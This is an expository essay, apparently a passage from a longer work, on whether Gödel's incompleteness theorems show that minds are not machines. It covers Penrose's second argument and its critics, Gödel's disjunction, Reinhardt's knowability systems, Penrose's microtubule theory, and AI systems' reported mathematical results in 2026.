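4. Therefore G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true", by reasoning that I fully trust. So the conditional is something I can prove.
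6. On the supposition, F proves everything that I can prove. So F proves the conditional.
7. F′ contains F and also has the axiom "I am F". So F′ proves G(F′).
8. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. Since F could have been any formal system with enough arithmetic, no such system captures my powers of proof.

When Lucas supposed himself to be the machine, he reached the truth of the Gödel sentence only under that supposition. Penrose goes further and treats the whole conditional as mathematics he can assert outright, so F must contain it if F captures his reasoning. The argument doesn't require anyone to examine F, so F can be arbitrarily long and obscure.

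Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this version and called it more worthy of attention than the earlier ones. Penrose considered it the core of the book and was puzzled that Chalmers was the only commentator to discuss it in detail. The two disagreed about how much it would prove. Chalmers read the supposition as "I know that I am F", in which case the argument would show only that nobody could ever find out which system they are. Penrose insisted that the argument needs only the supposition "I am F".

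In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern writes the argument out in symbols and identifies two premises that Penrose leaves unstated. K(A) means that A is humanly provable by any method, not just in a particular system.

- **Truth:** K(A) → A. Whatever is humanly provable is true. Steps 2 and 3 depend on this.
- **Necessitation:** anyone who has proved A may conclude K(A). Step 5 depends on this.

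John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed that these two premises contradict each other in any theory with a little arithmetic, although each seems plausible. Truth seems plausible because a proof of something false would not be a proof, and Necessitation because having proved a sentence is excellent evidence that it is provable. Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence D that is equivalent to not-K(D). Suppose K(D). Then D holds by Truth, and so not-K(D). This contradicts the supposition, so we have proved not-K(D), and therefore D. Necessitation then gives K(D), which contradicts not-K(D). This derivation doesn't involve F or any machine. If Penrose's premises are inconsistent on their own, the contradiction at step 8 is no reason to reject the supposition that I am F.

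### Can anyone be certain of being sound?

Chalmers had already made this diagnosis in 1995, with a derivation suggested to him by Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators. It assumes that the reasoner is certain of being consistent, which is a weaker assumption than Truth. Let B(A) mean "I unassailably believe A". Chalmers assumes that a reasoner who can assert A can also assert B(A), and that the reasoner knows this. He also assumes that the reasoner knows its beliefs include whatever follows from them by simple logical steps. The reasoner also accepts ordinary arithmetic and asserts not-B(0 = 1).

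1. Construct a sentence G such that G ↔ not-B(G).
2. If I believe G, then I believe that I do not believe it, because of the equivalence. I also believe that I do believe it. So B(G) → B(0 = 1).
3. Hence, if I do not believe that 0 = 1, I do not believe G, and G is true.
4. I am certain that I do not believe that 0 = 1. So I assert G, which amounts to asserting not-B(G).
5. But since I can assert G, I can also assert B(G). I have contradicted myself.

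This is the proof of the second incompleteness theorem with "I believe" in place of "S proves". It doesn't assume that the reasoner is computable, so a reasoner with powers beyond any machine would reach the same contradiction. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that we may well be sound but cannot be unassailably certain of it.

McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, shows with an example that Gödel's argument can apply even when no program can list a theory's axioms. The example is the set theory ZFC with every true sentence of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, but the language of set theory can define them, and therefore also what the enlarged theory proves. That is enough for Gödel's construction. If the theory is sound, it has a true Gödel sentence that it does not prove, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

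McCullough also describes an experiment in which a probe reads a person's beliefs directly and answers each question by flashing a light marked "yes" or "no". The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person comes to believe that it will not, it flashes and the belief is false. If the person's beliefs are sound, the "no" light stays dark, so the correct answer is "no", but the person cannot correctly believe this, however intelligent they are. A person who reasons "my beliefs are sound, so the answer must be no" makes the "no" light flash and is therefore wrong.

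Any mathematical theory of the brain, computable or not, would let us define which sentences an ideal human brain finds unassailable, and McCullough can use that definition to construct a Gödel sentence for people. If we were still certain of our own soundness, no mathematical theory of the brain could be correct. This is awkward for Penrose, who wants a scientific theory of the mind. He accepted much of this argument in his reply. He agreed that the theory he is looking for must go beyond oracle machines, which are Turing machines that can look up whether any ordinary program halts. It must also go beyond machines that can look up whether those machines halt, and so on through a long transfinite series. He wrote, "We enter very nebulous areas of mathematical logic".

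### Limiting what one is certain about

The logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. He also listed a series of technical errors in *Shadows*. For example, Penrose had written that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to its axioms always gives another consistent system. Feferman's counterexample is Peano Arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". By the second theorem, this system is consistent. But its Gödel sentence implies that it is consistent, and hence that Peano Arithmetic is too, so adding that sentence contradicts the extra axiom. Penrose had also misdescribed ω-consistency and credited Rosser with Gödel's second theorem. Feferman thought such errors should give readers pause but did not by themselves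 undermine the case. Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings.

One of Feferman's complaints, that *Shadows* used "sound" in two senses, turned out to be useful to Penrose. Sometimes the word meant that a system proves no false sentence of arithmetic, and sometimes only that it proves no false P-sentence, Penrose's term for a sentence of the form "this computation never halts". The Gödel sentence of a formal system is a P-sentence, and a system with enough arithmetic proves no false P-sentences if and only if it is consistent.

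In his reply to Chalmers, Penrose agrees that unlimited trust in one's own beliefs leads to paradox, just as reasoning about the set of all sets does. But he says that mathematicians need to trust themselves only about P-sentences. He imagines a being that asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. In its "internal musings", it can be certain that everything it asserts is true without contradicting itself. The sentence "I do not believe G" would lead to a contradiction only if it were a P-sentence, and for this being it isn't one, because no computation generates the being's beliefs.

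The example shows that a reasoner can consistently be certain of its own soundness over a narrow enough range, but it does not rescue the second argument. "If I am F, then G(F′) is true" is not a P-sentence, because "I am F" is a claim about what people can prove. If F covers only P-sentences, the conditional is one of my musings, so F does not have to prove it, and F′ never proves G(F′). If F also covers the musings, I have to trust those too before I can call F′ sound, which brings back the contradiction that Myhill and Montague found. Stern finds that the argument fails at the same steps. If we restrict Truth and Necessitation to sentences of arithmetic, we can no longer infer the soundness of F′ from that of F, or treat the conditional as something that I have proved.

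Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, reached a similar verdict. The argument seems to require unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either invalidate the reasoning or rely on assumptions that a mechanist can reject. In 2001, the logician Per Lindström had also judged the argument inconclusive.

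Some modern theories allow sentences about truth to be true or false themselves without contradiction, so the argument might still have worked in one of them. Koellner (2018) examined it in such a system in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*. According to Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, Koellner's result is that mechanism can be neither proved nor refuted in that system.

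### "Unassailable" truth

There is also a more practical doubt about step 2, which says that my methods of proof are sound. Penrose knows that mathematicians make mistakes, so he applies the claim only to conclusions that they regard as unassailable. McDermott asks what counts as unassailable in practice. Publication in a good journal is not enough, since mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough to color any map until Percy Heawood pointed out the error in 1890. Waiting a hundred years would not be safe either, because some errors have lasted longer. McDermott suspects that unassailability is a subjective feeling, and he does not see how it can be both informal and guaranteed accurate.

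Kempe's case is less damaging than it looks, because the four-colour theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, and Penrose points out that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of their proof. Still, competent people accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years and had no way of telling it apart from a valid one.

Penrose answers that such errors are correctable. Mathematicians measure their work against an impersonal standard, and given enough time they can normally tell whether an argument meets it. His claim concerns what human understanding can perceive in principle. He embraces McDermott's puzzle about a notion that is informal and yet guaranteed, because he has been arguing that no computation could supply such a thing. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse.

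A mechanist only has to say that nobody has a guarantee that mathematics is sound, not that it is unsound. Science got along without that guarantee in Kempe's day. The appeal to an ideal standard is weaker still, because Penrose grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" to think that mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He then asks how computational beings could approach a non-computational ideal, but programs already do this. No program can list all the true P-sentences without also listing false ones, yet if ZFC is sound, a program that prints its theorems will keep finding more true ones forever.

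### From logic to microtubules

Penrose's proposal about physics assumes that his logical argument succeeds. He believes the mind is part of nature, so if no computer can simulate what mathematicians do, the laws of physics must include something that no computer can simulate. He finds no such thing in the established laws, so he looks for it where he considers them incomplete.

In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, such as being in two places. An equation due to Erwin Schrödinger describes how the superposition develops, and it leaves nothing to chance. When someone measures the particle, however, only one of the states turns up, at random, and physicists use a separate rule to calculate the odds. Penrose thinks that the two procedures are inconsistent with each other and that a better theory would explain how many states become one. In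 his proposal, called objective reduction, gravity is responsible. According to general relativity, mass bends space-time, so a mass in two places at once would mean two shapes of space-time at once, and he takes this to be unstable. The superposition lasts for roughly

t ≈ ħ/E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A single proton could remain in superposition for millions of years, but a visible object only for a tiny fraction of a second.

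Penrose explained in 1996 that the non-computable element would lie in which of the superposed states is selected, more than in when the selection happens. He had very little to support this. He described his own reasons for expecting non-computability as "admittedly far from conclusive", and in the nearest worked-out scheme, which Lajos Diósi proposed in 1989 and others amended, the selection is entirely random.

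Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for transport inside them. Their protein, tubulin, can switch between shapes. In the theory he developed with Penrose, tubulin molecules in thousands of neurons enter a shared superposition. When enough mass is involved, the superposition reduces to a single pattern, and this pattern alters the strength of the connections between neurons.

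Some critics pointed out that colchicine, a gout drug, breaks up microtubules but leaves patients conscious. Penrose replied that little of the drug reaches the brain and that most microtubules in neurons resist it. When asked why the liver, which also contains microtubules, is not conscious, he answered that microtubules in neurons are more stable and lie parallel to one another. Stanley Klein asked how a superposition could survive inside a microtubule, let alone spread from one neuron to the next. Penrose had no such answer to this. He said that Klein was "completely right" about the difficulty and called it a fundamental problem. Chalmers objected that it is no easier to see why quantum processes should produce consciousness than why computations should.

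### Decoherence and the experiments

Klein's difficulty is now usually called decoherence. A superposition has observable effects only while it stays isolated, and collisions with surrounding molecules destroy it. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modeled a different kind of superposition from the one in their theory. Their corrections raise the time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still too short, so they relied on further shielding by ions, ordered water and a surrounding gel to make up the difference.

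Later experiments have tested parts of the theory. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported signs that microtubules exhibit superradiance, in which many molecules absorb and emit ultraviolet light collectively. Superradiance is a quantum effect, but in 1996 Penrose judged that an earlier proposal about it might not be sufficient, because it is not the kind of coherence his theory requires. In another 2024 study, rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anesthesia, but they could do so without any long-lived superposition.

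Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested the physics in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, looking for the faint radiation that particles should emit if gravity reduces superpositions in the way Diósi described. In 2021 they reported that their measurements ruled out the simplest version of the model. Penrose has not committed to a detailed mechanism, so a form of objective reduction without this radiation remains possible.

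Even clear proof of long-lived superpositions in neurons would not show that the brain does anything non-computable. A Turing machine can calculate the predictions of ordinary quantum theory to any desired accuracy, though this may take an enormous amount of time, and random outcomes do not help anyone recognize mathematical truths reliably. Penrose accepts that no experiment could directly show non-computability, just as none could directly show that the world is deterministic. Physicists would have to confirm a new theory by testing its predictions, and then prove mathematically that it is non-computable. He admitted in 1996 that this put him at a disadvantage, since the theory "has yet to be discovered".

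## What did Gödel conclude, and what can be proved about minds and machines?

Gödel was convinced that the human mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, ten years before Lucas's paper, he drew a weaker conclusion, now known as Gödel's disjunction: either the mind surpasses every finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human could conceive would settle them. He added that both might be true. The lecture was not published until 1995, so Lucas and his early critics argued without it.

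### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel distinguished mathematics in the objective sense, which is everything true, from mathematics in the subjective sense, which is everything people can prove. "People" here means an idealized mathematician with unlimited time and memory, and "prove" covers any conclusive mathematical argument, whatever system it belongs to. The first theorem is that no sound formal system contains all of objective mathematics. This is not directly about what people can prove, so Gödel needed a further argument to draw a conclusion about them. Koellner (2018) reconstructs that argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. For arithmetic, it runs roughly as follows.

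1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the sentences that the idealized mathematician can prove.
2. She can prove only truths, so F is sound.
3. By the first theorem, there is a true sentence G that F does not prove. F does not prove not-G either, because not-G is false.
4. F proves everything she can prove, so she can prove neither G nor not-G. Whether G is true is an absolutely unsolvable problem.
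5. So if there are no absolutely unsolvable problems, there is no such F, and she surpasses every machine.

Step 2 is an assumption about people that Gödel took for granted. Someone who thinks we may be machines with a hidden contradiction can reject the disjunction, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence and leaves no problem unsolved.

Gödel described the unsolvable problem as a Diophantine problem, one about whole-number solutions of equations. Yuri Matiyasevich and others later showed that a system's Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solution. So if the mathematician is a machine, some equation has no whole-number solution, but she can never prove it.

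Gödel also saw that the argument does not refute mechanism. If the mathematician can prove that F is sound, she can prove that F is consistent. F cannot prove its own consistency, so she is not F. Penrose reached the same conclusion about "knowably sound" algorithms 43 years later. But Gödel added that she may still be equivalent to a system whose soundness she cannot prove. The mind would then be a finite machine that does not fully understand its own workings and mistakes this inability for boundlessness. He later told Hao Wang that such a machine might be "empirically discoverable".

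Krajewski imagines how that could happen. Robots on the Moon evolve for many generations until one of them, Luke, has exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Luke's program is too intricate for anyone to analyze, so nobody can show that the two are equivalent. Lucas can say that Luke's Gödel sentence is true if Luke is consistent, but Luke can say the same about himself and about Lucas.

Gödel favored the view that the mind surpasses machines because he shared Hilbert's conviction that mathematics contains no problem people can never solve. If that conviction is right, his disjunction implies that the mind surpasses machines. He could point out that his own undecidable sentences are not absolutely unsolvable, since each becomes provable once one adds further levels of sets. This shows that people can get past many particular limits, but it falls far short of showing that they can eventually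 solve every problem, and Gödel didn't claim that this had been shown. He thought a proof that the mind surpasses machines would first require a solution to the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. With that solution, he told Wang, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". Penrose's second argument, which runs into such a paradox, is the closest anyone has come to the proof Gödel hoped for.

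Gödel also argued in the lecture that both alternatives conflict with materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be reduced to the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If unsolvable problems exist, mathematics is not our own creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. Both inferences are less secure than the disjunction itself. Penrose would reject the first, because he thinks physical processes in the brain are non-computable. Chess is a counterexample to the premise about creators, since its inventors did not know whether White can force a win.

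### A symbol for "knowable"

Steps 1 to 5 rely on an informal notion of what a mathematician can prove. To find out exactly what follows from this notion, logicians added it to formal arithmetic as a symbol, K, with its own rules. Myhill introduced systems of this kind in 1960, and William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed them in the 1980s. For a sentence A, KA means that the idealized mathematician can prove A, or for short that A is knowable. Koellner uses four rules for K.

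- Every logical truth is knowable.
- If A → B and A are both knowable, so is B.
- KA → A. Whatever is knowable is true.
- KA → KKA. If A is knowable, it is knowable that A is knowable.

The mathematician also knows these rules and the axioms of Peano Arithmetic.

Myhill and Montague had derived a contradiction from similar rules by constructing a sentence that means "this sentence is unknowable". Their construction treats knowability as a property of the numbers that code sentences. Here K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, so Gödel's coding cannot produce that sentence. Truth also needs a restriction, so Koellner applies Tarski's rules only to sentences that do not contain the word "true". One of these rules is that "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true.

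Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction from these rules in 1986. Gödel had called it a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner thinks the proof vindicates him, in a sense. The rules assume that the mathematician knows every logical truth, even though most have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants her this because the more she knows, the easier it should be for Lucas and Penrose to show that she surpasses machines.

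### Knowing that one is a machine, and knowing which

Reinhardt distinguished three claims that a mechanist might make about her.

- She is some machine.
- She knows that she is some machine.
- There is a particular machine that she knows herself to be.

Here, "she is machine number e" means that machine e prints exactly the arithmetical sentences she can prove. Reinhardt showed that the last claim contradicts the rules. Suppose she knows she is machine number e. She also knows that everything she can prove is true, so she knows that everything e prints is true, and hence that e never prints "0 = 1". This last fact is the arithmetical sentence Cons(e), and since she can prove it, e prints it. By the second theorem, e is then inconsistent, which contradicts the fact that it prints only truths.

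Suppose she knows only that she is some machine. She can still reason that whichever machine she is must be consistent. But that is not a sentence of the form Cons(e), because she has no number to put in place of e, just as someone can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Even if someone gives her the right program, she may be able to follow every instruction in it and still be unable to prove that it is hers. So she never reaches the sentence that would cause the trouble.

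Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showed that no cleverer derivation from these rules can succeed either. Reinhardt proved that "she is some machine" is consistent with the rules, and conjectured that "she knows that she is some machine" is too. Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000, with a much harder construction. So no argument that uses only these rules can refute mechanism, or even show that people could never know it to be true. Benacerraf had suggested informally that we might be machines without being able to find out which, and these results make his suggestion mathematically precise. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose confused mechanism itself with the claim about a particular machine, which incompleteness does refute.

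The results show that opponents of mechanism need another premise, though not that mechanism is true. The obvious candidate is that the mathematician can tell of every formal system whether it is consistent. She would then surpass every machine, but this premise is too strong. Koellner illustrates what it requires by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, one saying that a certain computation never halts. If the hypothesis is false, the computation halts, Peano Arithmetic can prove that it halts, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged system is sound. Knowing whether this one system is consistent therefore amounts to knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew when Koellner wrote in 2018. Someone who could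 do the same for every system could settle every P-sentence. No machine can do that, so assuming from the start that the mathematician can is assuming the conclusion.

### A system built for Penrose's second argument

These rules cannot express Penrose's second argument, which applies "true" and "provable" to sentences that contain those very words. In the second part of his analysis, Koellner uses a system that allows this, called DTK. Gödel's disjunction is still provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid. DTK neither proves nor refutes mechanism, and the same holds for the claim that absolutely unsolvable problems exist. Stronger rules for provability do not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change in the theory of truth would either.

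DTK avoids paradox by treating some sentences as indeterminate. Koellner objects that Penrose twice applies a rule to an indeterminate sentence, once to conclude that it is true and once to conclude that it is provable. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* disputes this and argues that one can interpret these sentences as ranging only over arithmetic, which makes both steps legitimate. It still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

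The choice of system matters more than Koellner's summary suggests. In *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, Stern describes a reasonable-looking theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's overall strategy yields a sound argument against mechanism. Stern does not believe the conclusion, because the argument exploits a pathological feature of the theory. So one can get a proof that the mind is not a machine by choosing suitable rules for "true" and "provable", but one must then defend those rules, and nobody has a set that is both strong enough for the proof and independently convincing.

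### What happens to someone who always answers

Krajewski's 2020 theorems concern only the replies that someone like Lucas gives to the machines put before him, and they need no rules about knowledge. Suppose he has a method with three properties.

- It is computable. Given the number of a machine, a fixed procedure produces the reply, which is a sentence of arithmetic.
- It gives a reply to every consistent machine. It may also reply to some inconsistent ones.
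- Its reply to a consistent machine is a sentence which that machine does not print.

Krajewski proves that the method's replies, taken together, are inconsistent. The proof does not require the replies to be Gödel sentences, or even to be true. Because the method is computable, some machine prints all of the replies and nothing else. If the replies were consistent, the machine would be too, so the method would have a reply to it that the machine does not print, which is impossible because the machine prints all of them.

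Penrose says he would need to answer only sound machines. Replacing "consistent" with "sound" throughout gives a second theorem, with almost the same proof. By this theorem, the method's replies to sound machines, and to any others it answers, include at least one falsehood.

No computable method can answer every consistent machine without also answering an inconsistent one. Gödel's own method answers a machine with its Gödel sentence, which is false if the machine is inconsistent, as it was for Quine's inconsistent system. Anyone who asserts the false sentence contradicts elementary arithmetic, because a calculation can confirm that the machine proves the sentence.

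Critics of the theorem object to its computability condition because, if people are not machines, their replies need not follow a program. Krajewski answers that Lucas and Penrose do rely on a mechanical recipe, Gödel's or Turing's, and that if they claim some further, non-computable skill in choosing replies, they assume what they set out to prove. He is right about this, but he overstates the result when he says that Lucas himself is inconsistent. Lucas answers only machines that come with a guarantee of consistency, so he may never assert a falsehood. But this leaves some consistent machines unanswered, and he has not shown that he isn't one of them.

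### Can Peano Arithmetic prove its own consistency after all?

All of these arguments rely on the assumption that Cons(S), the sentence that no number codes a proof of "0 = 1" in S, expresses that S is consistent. Artemov (2026) denies this in *Provability of Consistency*. He accepts Gödel's proof that Peano Arithmetic does not prove Cons(PA), but he rejects the usual interpretation that the system's consistency cannot be proved by the system's own means.

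His objection starts from the fact that the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true of larger structures as well as the ordinary whole numbers. These structures contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by further elements that behave like infinitely large numbers. In some of them, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". This element corresponds to no actual proof, since actual proofs are finite, but it makes Cons(PA) false in that structure. Cons(PA) is therefore not a theorem, because a theorem must be true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Artemov concludes that Cons(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency. In his view, the claim that Peano Arithmetic is consistent is an endless series of separate statements: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

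Logicians have long known that Peano Arithmetic proves every statement in this series. Artemov adds what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program that takes any number n and writes out a Peano Arithmetic proof of the nth statement, and a single proof, also in Peano Arithmetic, that the program always succeeds. Mathematicians often argue this way without naming it, for instance when they show how to prove a certain form of induction for any formula.

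Given a supposed proof, Artemov's program first finds how complex its most complex formula is. For each level of complexity, some formula of arithmetic defines truth for sentences up to that level, though no formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. The program uses the definition for the level it found to show that the axioms in the supposed proof are true and that each step preserves truth. Every line is therefore true, so the last line cannot be "0 = 1", which is false.

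The selector proof does not give a proof of Cons(PA) because longer and more complex proofs need ever stronger induction axioms, so no finite portion of Peano Arithmetic is enough for the whole series. If a finite portion were enough, the selector proof would turn into an ordinary proof of Cons(PA). On Artemov's reading, the second theorem rules out only consistency proofs that stay within a finite portion.

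Artemov describes a selector that shows how little the formal definition requires. Given n, it checks by calculation whether n codes a proof of "0 = 1". If n does not, the calculation is the desired proof. If n does, the selector uses the contradiction to derive that n does not, since a contradiction implies everything. Peano Arithmetic can verify that this program always produces a proof, but that would reassure no one that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Artemov therefore requires that a selector proof also formalize a genuine informal argument. He points out that the usual approach needs a similar judgment, because Peano Arithmetic does prove some artificial consistency sentences. That is a fair reply, but it makes the case for consistency depend on the informal argument. Someone who seriously doubted the axioms of induction would not be persuaded by an argument that uses them at every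 level.

Artemov says that machines can prove their own consistency, and that this dismantles the case made by Lucas and Penrose. His result does count against the popular version of their argument, in which a person can establish the machine's consistency but the machine cannot. Lucas's own argument needs only a true sentence that the machine does not prove, whatever the sentence expresses. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, Cons(PA) is still such a sentence, since it is true when read as a claim about the ordinary whole numbers, and Artemov agrees that Peano Arithmetic does not prove it. Turing's version does not use a consistency sentence at all. Lucas's argument fails because he cannot know that the relevant machine is consistent, and that objection holds whether or not Artemov is right.

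Artemov's proof appeared in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in 2025, and other logicians have worked on selector proofs since. E. Gadsby proved the result about finite portions, and a 2026 preprint by Harald Grobner extends the method to set theory. The method has limits, since Peano Arithmetic has no selector proof of the consistency of the system formed by adding Cons(PA) to it. The philosophical reading has much less support. Artemov presents it as correcting a view that logicians have held for nearly a century, and he quotes the *Encyclopædia Britannica* as an example of a standard reference work that states that view.

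### Who is the idealized mathematician?

Koellner accepts the terms of the debate for the sake of argument. He compares this to entering Kafka's castle, where one starts with an implausible scenario and reasons from there, but he is skeptical of the scenario. Logicians agree on rules for truth, at least in simple cases, but not on how ideal the idealized mathematician is supposed to be. Koellner thinks even the assumption that she knows every logical truth is unjustified.

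A Turing machine is also an idealization, since no computer has unlimited memory, but a computer's program already determines what it would do with more. Nothing comparable determines what a human being would believe after a million years of thought. We could imagine a mathematician who applies today's methods of proof forever without error, and a machine could match her. We could also imagine one who finds the right new axiom whenever the old ones are not enough, and perhaps no machine could do that. Both are free from limits of time and memory, and we cannot tell from the facts about actual mathematicians, who die and make mistakes, which of them is the idealized version of us.

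Wang raised a related doubt about the sentence "I am consistent". Krajewski notes that people who say this usually mean that they try to avoid contradictions and that their methods are reliable. An arithmetical sentence about code numbers is very different, and to write one for a person we would first need a formal system that captures what the person can prove.

Gödel's disjunction has the same weakness, because both of its alternatives are about what the idealized mathematician can prove. Reinhardt derived it from certain rules for K. Whether the disjunction is a fact about human beings depends on whether "everything a human mind could ever prove" is a definite collection of sentences, and no theorem settles that.

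## What does AI's record in mathematics show?

We can observe how well computers do real mathematics, though we can't observe an idealized mathematician. People who doubt that computers can match us often conflate two claims. The first is that no machine could, even in principle, prove everything an idealized mathematician could. The second is that computers will get stuck on problems that good mathematicians can solve, because they will lack the insight that real mathematics needs. Lucas argued for the first claim. Penrose believes both, because he thinks mathematicians rely on non-computational understanding in their everyday work.

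AI's record in mathematics is good evidence about insight but almost no evidence about what is possible in principle. When an AI system proves a famous conjecture from the standard axioms, a simple program that prints the theorems of ZFC would also have reached that theorem, perhaps after trillions of years. Failures are equally weak evidence, because one program's failure doesn't show that every possible program would fail. The record bears on what is possible in principle only indirectly. If the success of human mathematicians seemed to require a non-computational faculty, similar success by computers makes that explanation less necessary.

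### The results of 2026

In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Since then, AI systems have solved many problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

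Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them on a single day, 6 October 2026. The company listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time.

Only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If computers were fast but had no insight, we would expect counterexamples to make up more of their results, because a program can search for them by testing an enormous number of cases.

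One of the general results is VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be formed by multiplying together one entry from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products carry a minus sign. There is a fast method for the determinant, but VP ≠ VNP implies that any method for the permanent needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Testing cases could never establish this, because it covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in the blog post *I've been drinking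 wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known estimate. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to work on the conjecture. Claude raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model did not prove the conjecture, and Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

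On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he discovered it "working with Claude". The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, which is probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). There is no readable paper. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

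Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge led the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that the proof took months of repeated work under expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

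Other people then checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks.

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
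- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

These checks leave no reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they don't show how much of the insight was Claude's. The research group Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It declined to count one problem because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. The Riemann proof is probably a similar case. It is strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but the single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

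The proof also shows that Peano Arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent, which settles Koellner's example from the debate about idealized mathematicians. People had not established this by insight alone in more than 160 years of work on the hypothesis, and they learned it with a computer's help.

### Penrose's chess positions

Penrose has his own examples of what computers cannot understand. In a chess position he discusses in *Shadows of the Mind*, Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but White's pawns form an unbroken wall that the black pieces cannot cross. White can draw by moving the king around behind the wall until the game ends. Deep Thought, a chess computer that had beaten grandmasters, instead used a pawn to capture a rook, which opened the wall and made White's position hopeless.

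The Penrose Institute published a similar chess position in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's four pawns. The queen and rooks are stuck in a corner behind a tangle of pawns, and all three bishops are on dark squares, so they can never attack a light one. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares and not capturing either rook with a pawn, which would free the black queen. People quickly see that the position is a draw, but the chess program Fritz evaluated it as winning for Black.

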